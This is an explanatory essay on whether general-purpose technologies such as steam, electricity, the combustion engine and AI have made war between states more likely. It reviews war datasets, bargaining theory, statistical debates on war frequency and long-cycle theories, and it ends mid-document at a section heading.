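# General-purpose technologies and war between states: steam, electricity, oil and AI

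## Which transitions, which conflicts, and how one could cause the other

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard historical examples, and many economists and political scientists now include artificial intelligence (AI). The earlier technologies raised output, changed armies and navies, and created a large demand for particular materials, such as coal for steam engines and copper for electrical wiring. People have long asked whether changes this large made states more likely to fight one another. The question is now of more practical interest because AI needs advanced chips, certain minerals and a great deal of electric power, and governments compete over all of these.

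### The technologies and their dates

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a study of electricity's effects on armed forces, lists three characteristics of general-purpose technologies on which economists largely agree. These technologies have great scope for improvement, many sectors use them in many ways, and their full benefits come only when related technologies change too. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity once advances in machine tools let a separate motor drive each machine. Aircraft engines improved continually and worked well with other technologies, but they do not qualify because their range of uses is narrow.

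Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand the list to six characteristics. One addition that bears directly on conflict is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, so much of the economy stops without it. Its inputs, meaning the materials, fuels or manufactured goods it needs, may be easier to replace. A steam engine can burn wood or coal, and either steam or falling water can turn a generator. How much a state stands to lose when a supplier cuts it off therefore depends on the input as well as the technology.

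Some scholars count only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution and others count many more, according to Bekar and colleagues, who favour the longer list. In an interview with EIG (2024), an American policy organisation, Ding gave the usual "big three" as electricity, the steam engine and the computer.

Oil is rightly missing from that list because it is an input. The technology is the internal combustion engine, which burns petrol or diesel to drive cars, lorries, tractors, ships and aircraft. Whether the engine qualifies depends on the definition. Bekar and colleagues would admit a technology with a single generic use if that use runs through most of the economy, as they think the railway's did. The American think tank ITIF (2018) also counts the engine, and reports an estimate that electricity and the internal combustion engine together produced 30 percent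 of US productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. Oil still belongs in the comparison because people name it as a cause of war more often than any other input, and much of the present worry about AI concerns inputs.

The dates are rough. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added little to British growth before 1830. Its largest effect came about a century after Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines came into use after 1850. Ding and Dafoe count the dynamo (1866) and the transformer (1886) among electricity's founding inventions, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the electrification of the American economy from 1894 to 1930. Drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, and its main use at first was in lamps. Nikolaus Otto built a working four-stroke engine in 1876. The Open University's *Technological change and economic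 growth* dates the rise of both electricity and the internal combustion engine to the end of the nineteenth century. Motor vehicles became common in the United States in the 1920s and in most other rich countries only after 1945. Oil overtook coal as the world's largest source of energy in the 1960s.

None of these periods has a clear start or end. Bekar and colleagues remark that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that the point of change in between is debatable. The end of a period is no easier to date. Ding and Dafoe point out that one could trace today's precision weapons back to nineteenth-century electrical work, so they treat a military transformation as complete when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. Any of the dates above could well be off by ten or twenty years, which is enough to move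 a world war from one period to another.

### What counts as a war

Most statistical work on war uses the lists of the Correlates of War Project, which start in 1816. The political scientist David Singer and the historian Melvin Small began the project. Under its rules, which Sarkees sets out in *The COW Typology of War*, an interstate war is sustained combat between the armed forces of recognised states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. Battle deaths include soldiers who died of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. A state counts as a participant if it lost 100 soldiers or had 1,000 in active combat. A simple count of wars gives the Second World War the same weight as a border war with 1,000 dead, so frequency and deadliness need to be analysed separately.

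Because wars are rare, researchers also count militarised disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* defines these as cases short of war in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. The dataset covers 1816 to 2014 and also marks which disputes escalated to war. Between 1993 and 2001 there were about 300 disputes but more than 500 disputing pairs of countries, because some disputes had many participants. For earlier years the project has not systematically coded who acted against whom, so anyone who counts country pairs must either assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other or consult historical sources.

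The counts of interstate wars and militarised disputes cover only recognised states. According to the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), a country before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France to qualify. Many African and Asian polities did not. When a recognised state fought such an opponent outside its own borders, the Correlates of War Project's *Extra-State Wars Codebook* (2023) classifies the fighting separately, as an extra-state war. Both counts therefore leave out colonial conquest.

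A single conflict can be classed first as an extra-state war and then as an interstate one. Sarkees lists France's war in Vietnam as extra-state from April 1882 and as interstate from 15 June 1884, because from then on France was fighting China, which the project recognises as a state. Early editions of the lists counted only the recognised state's losses in extra-state wars, since its opponents' deaths often went unrecorded. When the project began to count both sides' losses, the number of extra-state wars on the lists rose significantly.

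This matters a lot for steam, which spread at the height of European conquest overseas. A period that looks peaceful in the interstate figures may have been violent for the people those figures omit. Stockholm University's *HCD codebook v1* (2023) describes one attempt to fill this gap, a merged dataset for 1816 to 1945 that keeps the threshold of 1,000 deaths but includes many more non-Western states. Most of the statistical literature still uses the narrower lists.

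### Why a costly war needs explaining

Any proposed cause of war has to explain why the two governments did not settle without fighting. War costs both sides lives and money, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement they reached afterward. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard statement of this problem, gives the example of two states that must divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

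More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of whatever is in dispute. If both states are neutral towards risk, both prefer peace under any deal that gives A a share greater than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war, so such a deal exists as long as war costs something.

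Showing that a government wanted a coalfield, or stood to gain from one, therefore only partly explains why it fought for it. A full explanation must also include what stopped the two sides from settling. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to settle. First, states hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to bluff. If each side in the example is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Second, neither side can trust the other to keep to the deal. Fearon gives less weight to the idea that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

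There are four main ways in which a new technology might lead to war:

- A shift in relative power: the technology makes one state grow faster than another, and the state that is falling behind fights while it still has a good chance of winning.
- Cheaper means of war: the technology makes it easier to move, supply or arm troops, so governments attempt attacks that they would once have ruled out.
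- The wish to seize an input: a state attacks in order to take land that holds coal, oil or some other material on which the technology depends.
- The fear of denial: a state fights because it expects a rival to cut off an input that it cannot do without.

These mechanisms differ in how well they explain why bargains fail. A shift in relative power itself creates a reason, because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength. Fearon and others call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) likewise ties the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

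A fall in the cost of war is a weaker explanation on its own. If the cost in Fearon's example drops from $20 to $5 each, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war narrows from $30–$70 to $45–$55. A deal still exists, but the two sides have less room for bluff or error. The range can close altogether if a technology gives a large enough advantage to whichever side strikes first, because then neither can trust the other to hold back. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, and finds no leader who reasoned that way even in July 1914. New technology may do more harm by making wars hard to predict, since analysts in two countries can study the same untried weapons and reach opposite conclusions about who would win.

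The wish to seize an input is the mechanism least able to cause war without other causes. Coal and oil are traded daily, and a state can usually buy them for far less than a war would cost. Seizure is a more plausible motive for war when the land itself adds to military strength, since a state that gains part of it can then press for the rest. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon holds, however, that this mechanism works only where the smallest practicable transfer of land would sharply change the military odds. Nationalism may be a more common obstacle to settling disputes by transferring land. Princes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded provinces in a way that later governments, answerable to national publics, could not.

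Denial also involves a problem of trust, because a supplier that promises to keep selling can stop whenever it likes. Fearon argues that the United States led the 1991 war over Kuwait to prevent one state from controlling so much oil that it could dictate terms to buyers, not because it feared that Iraq would invade the United States. The categories easily overlap in practice, since this war also involved a shift in relative power.

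The bargaining approach treats each state as a single rational actor, which limits its use here. Fearon acknowledges that wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and taxpayers bear the burden are important, but sets them aside. A firm with mines abroad, or a general who wants to put a railway to use, may want a war that makes no sense for the country as a whole.

### Why the question is hard to test

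The obvious test, comparing how often states fought before, during and after each transition, is hard to run because there are only three transitions, or four with the computer, and each lasted for decades. The war lists open in 1816, nearly fifty years after Watt's patent and only about fifteen years before steam began to matter much for growth, so they cover almost none of the period before the first transition. Hardly any year since the 1830s falls outside a transition, which leaves few periods for comparison. American electrification ran until 1930, by which time motor vehicles were already spreading, and Jovanovic and Rousseau start the age of information technology in 1971. The First World War falls within both electrification and the early spread of the internal combustion engine, and could in principle count as evidence about either, or about steam, since steam railways carried the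 armies.

Other large changes came at the same time. Nationalism made territory harder to trade in the century when steam spread. European empires absorbed many polities that might otherwise have been listed as states, and their break-up after 1945 added dozens of new states, which multiplied the number of country pairs that could fight. Nuclear weapons arrived just as oil was becoming the world's main fuel. According to the bargaining account, they should make war between their owners less likely, because they make it so much more destructive. Any change in the frequency of great-power war after 1945 could therefore be due to nuclear weapons rather than oil.

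Causation may also run the other way. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's book on technology and economic leadership, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask whether wars drive the spread of new technology, and whether ambition comes before diffusion. They add that analysts can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. This creates a selection problem, because if war helped some technologies to spread, a list of technologies that spread widely will contain a disproportionate number linked to wars.

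Researchers have two partial remedies. They can compare country pairs within the same period, such as pairs in which one side has oil and pairs in which neither does. This yields thousands of observations, but far fewer independent ones, because a single world war supplies dozens of warring pairs. They can also read what leaders wrote and said to each other before choosing to fight. For a particular war, a cabinet minute about coal or oil can be better evidence than any correlation. But governments have always had reasons to misstate their motives, whether to hide a grab for resources or to promise their publics that the war would pay for itself.

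## How often states fought as steam, electricity and oil spread

*The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) counts the pairs of countries that came into military conflict in each year from 1870 to 2001, a period that covers the later spread of steam, most of electrification and the rise of oil. It uses the Correlates of War Project's list of militarised disputes, which grades each dispute from 1 (no military action) to 5 (war), and counts only those graded 3 or higher. The total therefore includes displays of force, such as sending warships or closing a border, as well as fighting. Because the paper counts pairs, a war between one country and a coalition of five adds five to the total.

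The number of conflicts rose by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. The University of Warwick's summary of the study, *Wars steadily increase for over a century*, gives averages of 6 conflicts a year between 1870 and 1913, 17 in the era of the world wars, 31 in the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s. Between 1914 and 1945 conflicts were concentrated in the two world wars, and afterwards the number returned to roughly its pre-1914 path. Excluding every conflict that involved the United States, about a tenth of the total, leaves the overall trend almost unchanged.

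Harrison and Wolf give two main causes. The number of states grew from 47 to 187 as empires and federations broke up, and new states often fight over their borders or were created by war. Break-up also changes how violence is classified, since fighting between two provinces counts as a civil war, while the same fighting between two successor states counts as an interstate conflict.

The other cause is that states became better able to afford war. Destructive power grew faster than the price of weapons. Governments also learned to tax and borrow far more. No sixteenth-century ruler raised more than about 5 percent of national income in central revenue, while Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union spent 60 to 70 percent of national income on the Second World War. Trade also helped. Britain fed itself from overseas through both world wars, while Russian and German cities went hungry in the first.

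New technologies would strengthen this second cause, because they raise output and make weapons and transport cheaper. There is less evidence for it, however. Harrison and Wolf ran regressions on the number of states, but they relied only on historical narrative for their argument about cheaper war.

### Disputes are not wars

Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) objected in *Wars are becoming less frequent* that most of the events in this count were nothing like wars. A coastguard that seizes a foreign fishing boat has "used force" under the project's rules. In May 1997 Canada seized four American boats after talks over salmon quotas failed, and released them once their captains had paid a fine. Deaths were recorded in only about a fifth of the recorded uses of force. The list counts each world war as one dispute but includes twelve disputes over the Spratly Islands, which have less than five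 square kilometres of land in the South China Sea. Counting pairs of countries also includes some that never fought each other, such as Finland and the United States in the Second World War.

Gleditsch and Pickering also suspect that minor incidents were less likely to be recorded in the nineteenth century than in the age of mass media, which would make the count rise even if such incidents were no more frequent. They preferred to count interstate wars, using a list of states less centred on Europe than the Correlates of War Project's. Their count rises until the second half of the nineteenth century, falls, reaches a smaller peak around the 1960s and then drops to a record low, with no interstate wars from 2004 to 2010. Crises with a heightened risk of war also became less common in a separate dataset that begins in 1918.

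Their statistics for the whole period support a weaker conclusion than their title. A straight line fitted to the yearly number of wars slopes slightly downward, but the slope is not statistically significant. A curve fits better but explains only about 15 percent of the variation. The figures support a decline since the 1960s much better than a steady decline since 1816.

Harrison and Wolf replied in 2012, before the criticism appeared in print, in a paper also titled *The Frequency of Wars*. They accepted that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war", and that only 107 of the 2,229 events they counted reached level 5. But they denied that the rest were trivial. In 844 of the 1,553 uses of force, the other side responded with action. The German occupation of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states are both listed as uses of force with no recorded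 deaths. The Second World War counts as about 155 pairs of states rather than one event, and it comes with at least 30 related disputes.

Harrison and Wolf gave two replies to the objection that early records are incomplete. First, the upward trend in uses of force and wars remains when the data before 1914 are excluded. Second, displays of force and other low-level disputes make up a larger share of recorded disputes in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s. One would expect a smaller share if historians had missed many of the early low-level disputes. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the true nineteenth-century share could have been even higher.

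Much of this dispute is about what counts as war. States confronted one another with some kind of force more often, but wars became rarer in the late twentieth century, so a smaller proportion of confrontations ended in war. The question of whether a technology made war more likely is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies confrontations or wars.

### Conflicts per state and per pair

Much of the rise in the total comes from the growing number of states. The 47 states of 1870 form 47 × 46 ÷ 2 = 1,081 pairs, and the 187 states of 2001 form 17,391. Dividing 6 conflicts by the 1870 figure and 36 by the 2001 figure gives a fall from about 0.56 percent of pairs a year to 0.21 percent. That calculation sets averages over whole periods against the number of states in a single year. Harrison and Wolf print the yearly figures, so one can add up the conflicts and the possible pairs across each period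 instead:

| Period | Average number of states | Conflicting pairs per year | Conflicting pairs per 100 states | Share of all pairs in conflict each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 46 | 6 | 13 | 0.59% |
| 1914–1945 | 60 | 17 | 28 | 0.94% |
| 1946–1990 | 125 | 31 | 25 | 0.37% |
| 1991–2001 | 186 | 36 | 19 | 0.21% |

Between the first and last periods, the total rose sixfold, while the risk for an average pair of states fell by almost two-thirds, with all of that fall coming after 1945.

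Clauset (2019) points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that dividing by pairs is also flawed because it assumes every pair is equally able to fight, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Bolivia and Estonia, for example, count as a pair but have little opportunity to fight each other. Even if the number of wars each year stayed the same, the rate per pair would fall whenever a new state appeared.

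Most states can fight only a few neighbours, however many states there are in the world, so conflicts per state may be the fairer measure. On that measure the risk doubled between the first two periods and has fallen since, but in the 1990s it was still about 50 percent higher than before 1914. In Harrison and Wolf's regression, a 1 percent rise in the number of states goes with a rise of about 1.6 percent in conflicts. That lies between the 1 percent expected if conflicts kept pace with states and the roughly 2 percent expected if they kept pace with pairs of states. The equation is too simple to pass their own diagnostic test, so the figure is only a rough guide.

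The reply to Gleditsch and Pickering includes a calculation of the conflict risk that one more state would add. In 1992–2001 a pair with at least one non-democracy had about a 0.3 percent chance of conflict each year. A new non-democracy joining 187 existing states would therefore have a 43 percent chance of at least one conflict in its first year, and would be almost certain to have one within ten years. The calculation also treats distant pairs and neighbours alike, but it shows how a tiny risk for each pair can add up to a large one for the world.

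The rate of conflict per pair of countries is better than the total for judging whether oil or electricity made two given countries more likely to fight, but the total matters more to someone worried about a crisis starting anywhere.

### Great-power wars beside the three transitions

Great powers seldom fought each other while steam spread. They fought five main wars between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the start of the First World War in 1914: the Crimean War (1853–56), France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870–71, and Russia against Japan in 1904–05. Four of the five fell within eighteen years, soon after high-pressure engines came into use, when steam's contribution to growth was near its height. But steam kept spreading after 1871, and no two European great powers fought each other for the next 43 years.

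Politics explains the cluster at least as well. Three of the four wars were connected with the unification of Italy and Germany. In *Only the dead*, Braumoeller (2019) offers an explanation for the quiet decades before 1853 that does not involve engines. He argues that peaceful periods depend on international orders, meaning shared expectations about how states will behave. His examples include the Concert of Europe, the arrangement through which the great powers consulted one another after 1815.

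The world wars began while electricity and motor vehicles were spreading, and large wars were unusually frequent in that period. Clauset counts an interstate war of 1823–2003 as large if it ranks in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Nine began in the 91 years before 1914, about one every ten years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. The rate in the decades after 1940, when oil overtook coal, was much closer to the rate in the age of steam than to the rate from 1914 to 1939.

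The timing of conflicts within the period also fits a technological explanation poorly. American factories were electrifying and car ownership was growing quickly in the 1920s, yet Harrison and Wolf's count averaged fewer than six conflicts a year from 1924 to 1932, as low as before 1914 even though there were more states. Since 1945, as cars have spread through the other rich countries, the great powers have fought each other only in Korea, where Chinese and American armies met.

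Dates like these can be evidence against a simple claim, such as that the spread of a new technology regularly brings great-power war within ten or twenty years. They are much less useful for confirming such a claim, because almost every war since the 1830s happened while some new technology was spreading and would seem to fit.

A somewhat better test is whether the countries furthest ahead with new technology started more conflicts. Income per head is a rough stand-in for how far a country had adopted steam, electricity and motor transport. Harrison and Wolf found that countries in the top quarter by income per head started about a quarter of disputes, in proportion to their number, and that this share did not rise over the 130 years. Countries with large total output, however, started more than their share. Half of all initiators had larger economies than 74 percent of other countries.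 Size therefore seems to have mattered more than technical advancement. Income figures before 1950 are patchy, though, so the early part of this result is less secure.

### Could chance explain the pattern?

The clustering of large wars between 1914 and 1939 may be less unusual than it looks. Clauset tested the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, in which small events are common and a few are enormous. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. When wars follow Richardson's pattern, long quiet spells and sudden, very large wars both occur without any change in the underlying cause.

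The 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 are consistent with Richardson's model. Clauset generated artificial histories that kept the real starting years but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. About 11 percent of these histories contained a 27-year stretch with ten or more large wars. In 62 percent, there was a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, so most of them included a period as quiet as the one after 1940. Because this main version of the test keeps the real starting years, it concerns the sizes of wars and gives little evidence about how many began. Clauset reports similar results from two other versions.

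There have been too few large wars for the test to show that nothing changed. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. If the process is constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is about 43 percent. Clauset also allows that opposite trends may have cancelled each other out, with European powers growing more peaceful while wars became more common in parts of Africa and Asia.

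Braumoeller reaches a similar view with simpler arithmetic. *An End to War?*, the Mershon Center's account of his research at Ohio State University, reports an average of two wars per century that engulfed the whole system of states over the past five hundred years, or a 2 percent chance in any one year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without such a war is about 24 percent (0.98^70). The gap would have to reach roughly 150 years before the chance fell below 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

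Braumoeller was disputing the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book, which argued that violence had declined. In a passage from his own book, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), Braumoeller reports that the median rate at which states began conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. According to a review on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), his case against a steady decline is rather convincing, but Pinker had never claimed one and had described an uneven and reversible fall in violence, mostly after 1945.

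*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) did find changes in the pattern of battle deaths, around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, using methods designed for data with a few enormous values. The break in the 1830s falls close to the time when steam began to matter for growth. Those of 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars, and would appear whatever had caused those wars. The results differ from Clauset's partly because Fagan and Knight's team searched for any date at which the pattern shifted, while Clauset asked whether the peace after 1945 is too long to be luck. Either way, there have been too few large wars to support an argument about three technologies.

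### Richer countries and battle deaths

New technology has made it possible to kill more people, but *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a study of war sizes from 1816 to 2007, found that wars had not become more severe even though the world's population had grown enormously.

*Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) compares battle deaths with economic development in three datasets, covering disputes, wars and smaller armed conflicts. Richer countries suffered fewer battle deaths, and so did their opponents. Better equipment and medicine alone don't seem to explain this, since one would expect them to reduce the richer side's losses and increase its opponent's.

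Gartzke argues that development changes what states fight about. In a farming economy, land and minerals are wealth, and armies fight hard to hold them. In an industrial economy, conquest is less profitable because wages are high, commodities are cheap to buy and occupying a hostile population takes a lot of expensive labour. Rich states still use force, often far from home, but more of their conflicts are over other governments' policies and fewer are over territory. Territorial conflicts tend to kill more people.

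This is evidence against the idea that industrial technology pushes states towards seizing land, at least for the countries that benefited most from it. But Gartzke expects conflicts between developed countries to be especially bloody when the stakes are fundamental, and gives the two world wars as examples. Averages are also a poor guide to such wars, because they are rare but account for a very large share of all battle deaths.

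### Counts up to 2026

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight interstate conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its records began in 1946. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts an interstate conflict once fighting between two states causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, a threshold between a display of force and a full war. The eight include conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria; NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) adds Thailand and Cambodia.

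Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 battle deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62 percent of the world total. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, finds more battle deaths, including those in civil wars, in the last five years than in the twenty years before 2021. Rustad adds that the regional escalation in the Middle East continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran.

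These numbers make Gleditsch and Pickering's picture of steadily rarer war look dated. Their record low was 2004 to 2010, which had no interstate wars, but the following fifteen years were less peaceful. This fits Clauset's warning about quiet spells.

The record of eight conflicts between states does not account for growth in the number of states. The 65 states of 1946 formed 2,080 pairs, so one conflict between two states that year would have given about the same rate per pair as eight do among today's more than 17,000 pairs. The rise from 2023 to 2025 also coincided with the rapid spread of generative AI, but PRIO attributes the rise to geopolitical rivalry and border disputes. Several of the conflicts, such as those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria, are much older than the technology.

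## When new technology lets one power overtake another

A new technology seldom makes every country stronger at the same pace. Cotton mills and steam engines spread through Britain well before Germany, and American factories electrified sooner than British ones. Many political scientists think international politics is most dangerous when the lead passes from one state to another. The best-known version of this idea is A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, from 1958, which holds that major war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the leading state and begins to overtake it. Organski explained the overtaking by industrial growth in general, while George Modelski and William Thompson's long-cycle theory links it to particular technologies.

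### From new industries to global war

In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson describe how invention can lead to war. Major inventions arrive in clusters, and each cluster tends to appear in one country first. There it creates leading sectors, which are new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. Their profits pay for a navy that can protect trade far from home. Growth in these industries eventually slows as rivals copy the methods, firms at home cling to products that still sell, and export markets fill up. Each state starts to fear that the others will shut it out of markets. Naval strength also spreads among the rivals, and a war over who will lead next becomes more likely.

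Rasler and Thompson measure leadership mainly by ships. A "global power" needs at least 10 percent of the leading states' combined ocean-going naval strength, and a "world power" needs half. Since 1494 only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have reached half.

Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, calls the pattern "twin peaks". One burst of innovation lifts a country to the top, a global war follows, and the victory helps to bring on another burst at home while most other participants are exhausted. Each burst, with its aftermath, lasts 40 to 60 years. Rasler and Thompson identify five global wars since the 1490s:

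| Global war | Winning side | Main challenger | Leader afterwards | Leader's new industries or trades before the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian and Indian Ocean Wars, 1494–1516 | Portugal, Spain, England | France | Portugal | West African gold | Indian pepper |
| Dutch-Spanish Wars, 1580–1608 | Netherlands, England, France | Spain | Netherlands | Baltic and Atlantic trade | Asian trade |
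| Wars of the Grand Alliance, 1688–1713 | Britain, Netherlands | France | Britain | Asian and American trade, especially sugar | Asian and American trade |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Britain, Russia | France | Britain | Cotton, iron | Railways, steam |
| First and Second World Wars, 1914–1945 | United States, Britain, France, Russia | Germany, Japan | United States | Steel, chemicals, electrical goods | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics |

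The main challenger lost every time. In the two most recent changes of leadership, the British took over from their Dutch allies, and later the Americans took over from their British allies. A leader's decline does not cause a global war by itself. Rasler and Thompson think the struggle at sea had to coincide with an attempt by a continental power, such as Napoleon's France, to dominate Europe.

Goldstein (1988), in *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, proposes a different link between growth and war. He compares the timing of the bloodiest great-power wars with long upswings and downswings in production. War severity begins to rise about ten years into an upswing and peaks about ten years into the following downswing. The full cycle lasts roughly fifty years. In his account, growth makes the wars bigger but not longer or more frequent.

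He gives two main reasons. Big wars are expensive, so governments fight them after long periods of prosperity, when treasuries are full. Growing economies also seek materials and markets abroad, where they come into conflict with one another. War then damages growth, and eventually governments can't afford more war. French output fell by more than 25 percent during the First World War and German output by more than 10 percent. In the Second World War, each fell by more than half.

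The argument about cost resembles Harrison and Wolf's explanation for the rising number of conflicts, which is that richer states could better afford to fight. But Goldstein's mechanism does not require one power to overtake another, so wars between the great powers could become bloodier even if they all grew at the same speed.

### Five wars in five centuries

The five global wars began at fairly regular intervals of 86, 108, 104 and 122 years, partly because of how Rasler and Thompson define them. They count a conflict as a global war only if it led to a new concentration of power under one leader. This excludes the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) and the Seven Years' War (1756–63), although great powers fought in both. They also count the two world wars as a single war with a twenty-year gap. Because they select wars by their results, their list cannot show how often a leader's decline ended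 in some other way.

The dates of the innovation waves also depend on the wars. In Thompson's table, the preparatory phase of each country's post-war burst covers almost exactly the years of the global war (1688–1713, 1792–1815 and 1914–1945). Waves dated this way will always fit the wars, but independent evidence on the technologies fits Thompson's dates less well. Thompson puts the high growth of railways and steam between 1815 and 1850, but steam's largest effect on British growth came after 1850. He puts the high growth of steel, chemicals and electrical goods between 1873 and 1914, whereas Jovanovic and Rousseau date American electrification from 1894 to 1930.

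Even the dates of the wars vary. Rasler and Thompson date the end of the first global war to 1516, but *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, another paper by Thompson, dates it to 1508.

The theory offers at most two cases for steam, electricity and oil. The war of 1792 began before steam mattered much to the British economy, when the new industries were cotton and iron, which leaves only 1914–1945. Rasler and Thompson tested parts of the chain with annual data and found that rapid growth in leading sectors came before economic leadership and a somewhat longer-lasting naval lead. But their data cover the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so they include only the British and American periods of leadership.

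If war followed a regular cycle, spectral analysis, which separates a series of numbers into repeating rhythms, should find a rhythm of about the right length. In 1991 the political scientist Nathaniel Beck argued that the statistical evidence for such a rhythm was an illusion. The economist Gerald Silverberg later pointed out that a random process in which shocks fade slowly can produce swings that look like waves. Goldstein's waves are sequences of phases that may vary in length, so the lack of a fixed rhythm does not refute them, but it makes them much harder to distinguish from chance.

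Goldstein calls his theory "a best guess" and treats the Second World War, which followed the depression of the 1930s, as an exception to a rule that fits earlier centuries better. Later history does not fit the rule either. If the post-war boom ended in 1973, as Thompson dates it, Goldstein's timing would put the next peak in great-power war in the early 1980s, but the great powers did not fight each other in those years. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, but that would mean the economic wave was no longer enough to produce a war.

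Thompson and Rasler's schedule also includes a forecast, with power spreading out in 2000–2030 and the next phase of global war in 2030–2050. Thompson has since become less definite. In 2012 he wrote that the process had presumably ended in 1945 but might move to East Asia, and he later suggested that the world might no longer have a single leading economy. Five cases with flexible dates are too few to justify a forecast for a particular twenty-year period.

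### How fast power has to shift

The long-cycle literature does not explain why a declining leader and its challenger would fight over the succession instead of settling it, the same problem as in Fearon's $100 example. The commitment problem is the most convincing answer, and it can be written as a short inequality.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in total, now and in the future. The weight on the future is *d*, so control of the prize today is worth 1 − *d* and control from tomorrow onwards is worth *d*. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war today and a lower chance *p*′ tomorrow. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c* either way, and the winner keeps the whole prize. Fighting today is then worth *p* − *c* to the declining state.

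If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer today is the entire prize for today, worth 1 − *d*. Tomorrow the rival will be stronger, and will have no reason to concede more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *p*′ − *c*. It could promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise. So the declining state fights if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*′ − *c*).

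If *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9, war today is worth 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9(*p*′ − 0.05), or 0.055 + 0.9*p*′. War is worth more than waiting only if *p*′ is below 0.55, so the chance of winning has to fall by more than five percentage points between today and tomorrow.

Suppose each period is a year and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 40 percent. If the fall is spread evenly over forty years, the state loses half a percentage point a year, a tenth of the loss that would make war worthwhile. The rising state can make up for each year's loss with a concession, so fighting is never the better choice. If the whole fall happens in one year, waiting is worth only 0.415 to the declining state, and it attacks. A steady fall leads to war only if it takes less than four years.

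The result depends a lot on how much governments care about the future. A *d* of 0.9 a year means the prize ten years from now counts about a third as much as it does today. With *d* = 0.95, war becomes worthwhile when the fall reaches about 2.4 points a year, and with *d* = 0.99 when it reaches slightly under half a point. A very patient government could therefore attack even during the forty-year decline, because one year of concessions is worth little to it compared with all the years to come.

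If the cost of war, *c*, is 0.5 or more in the example, war today is worth no more than 0.1 to the declining state, and the rival can match that by giving up the prize for one year. Attacking is then not worthwhile, however much strength the declining state will lose, as long as it can back down later instead of fighting a hopeless war.

### Slow diffusion and three industrial revolutions

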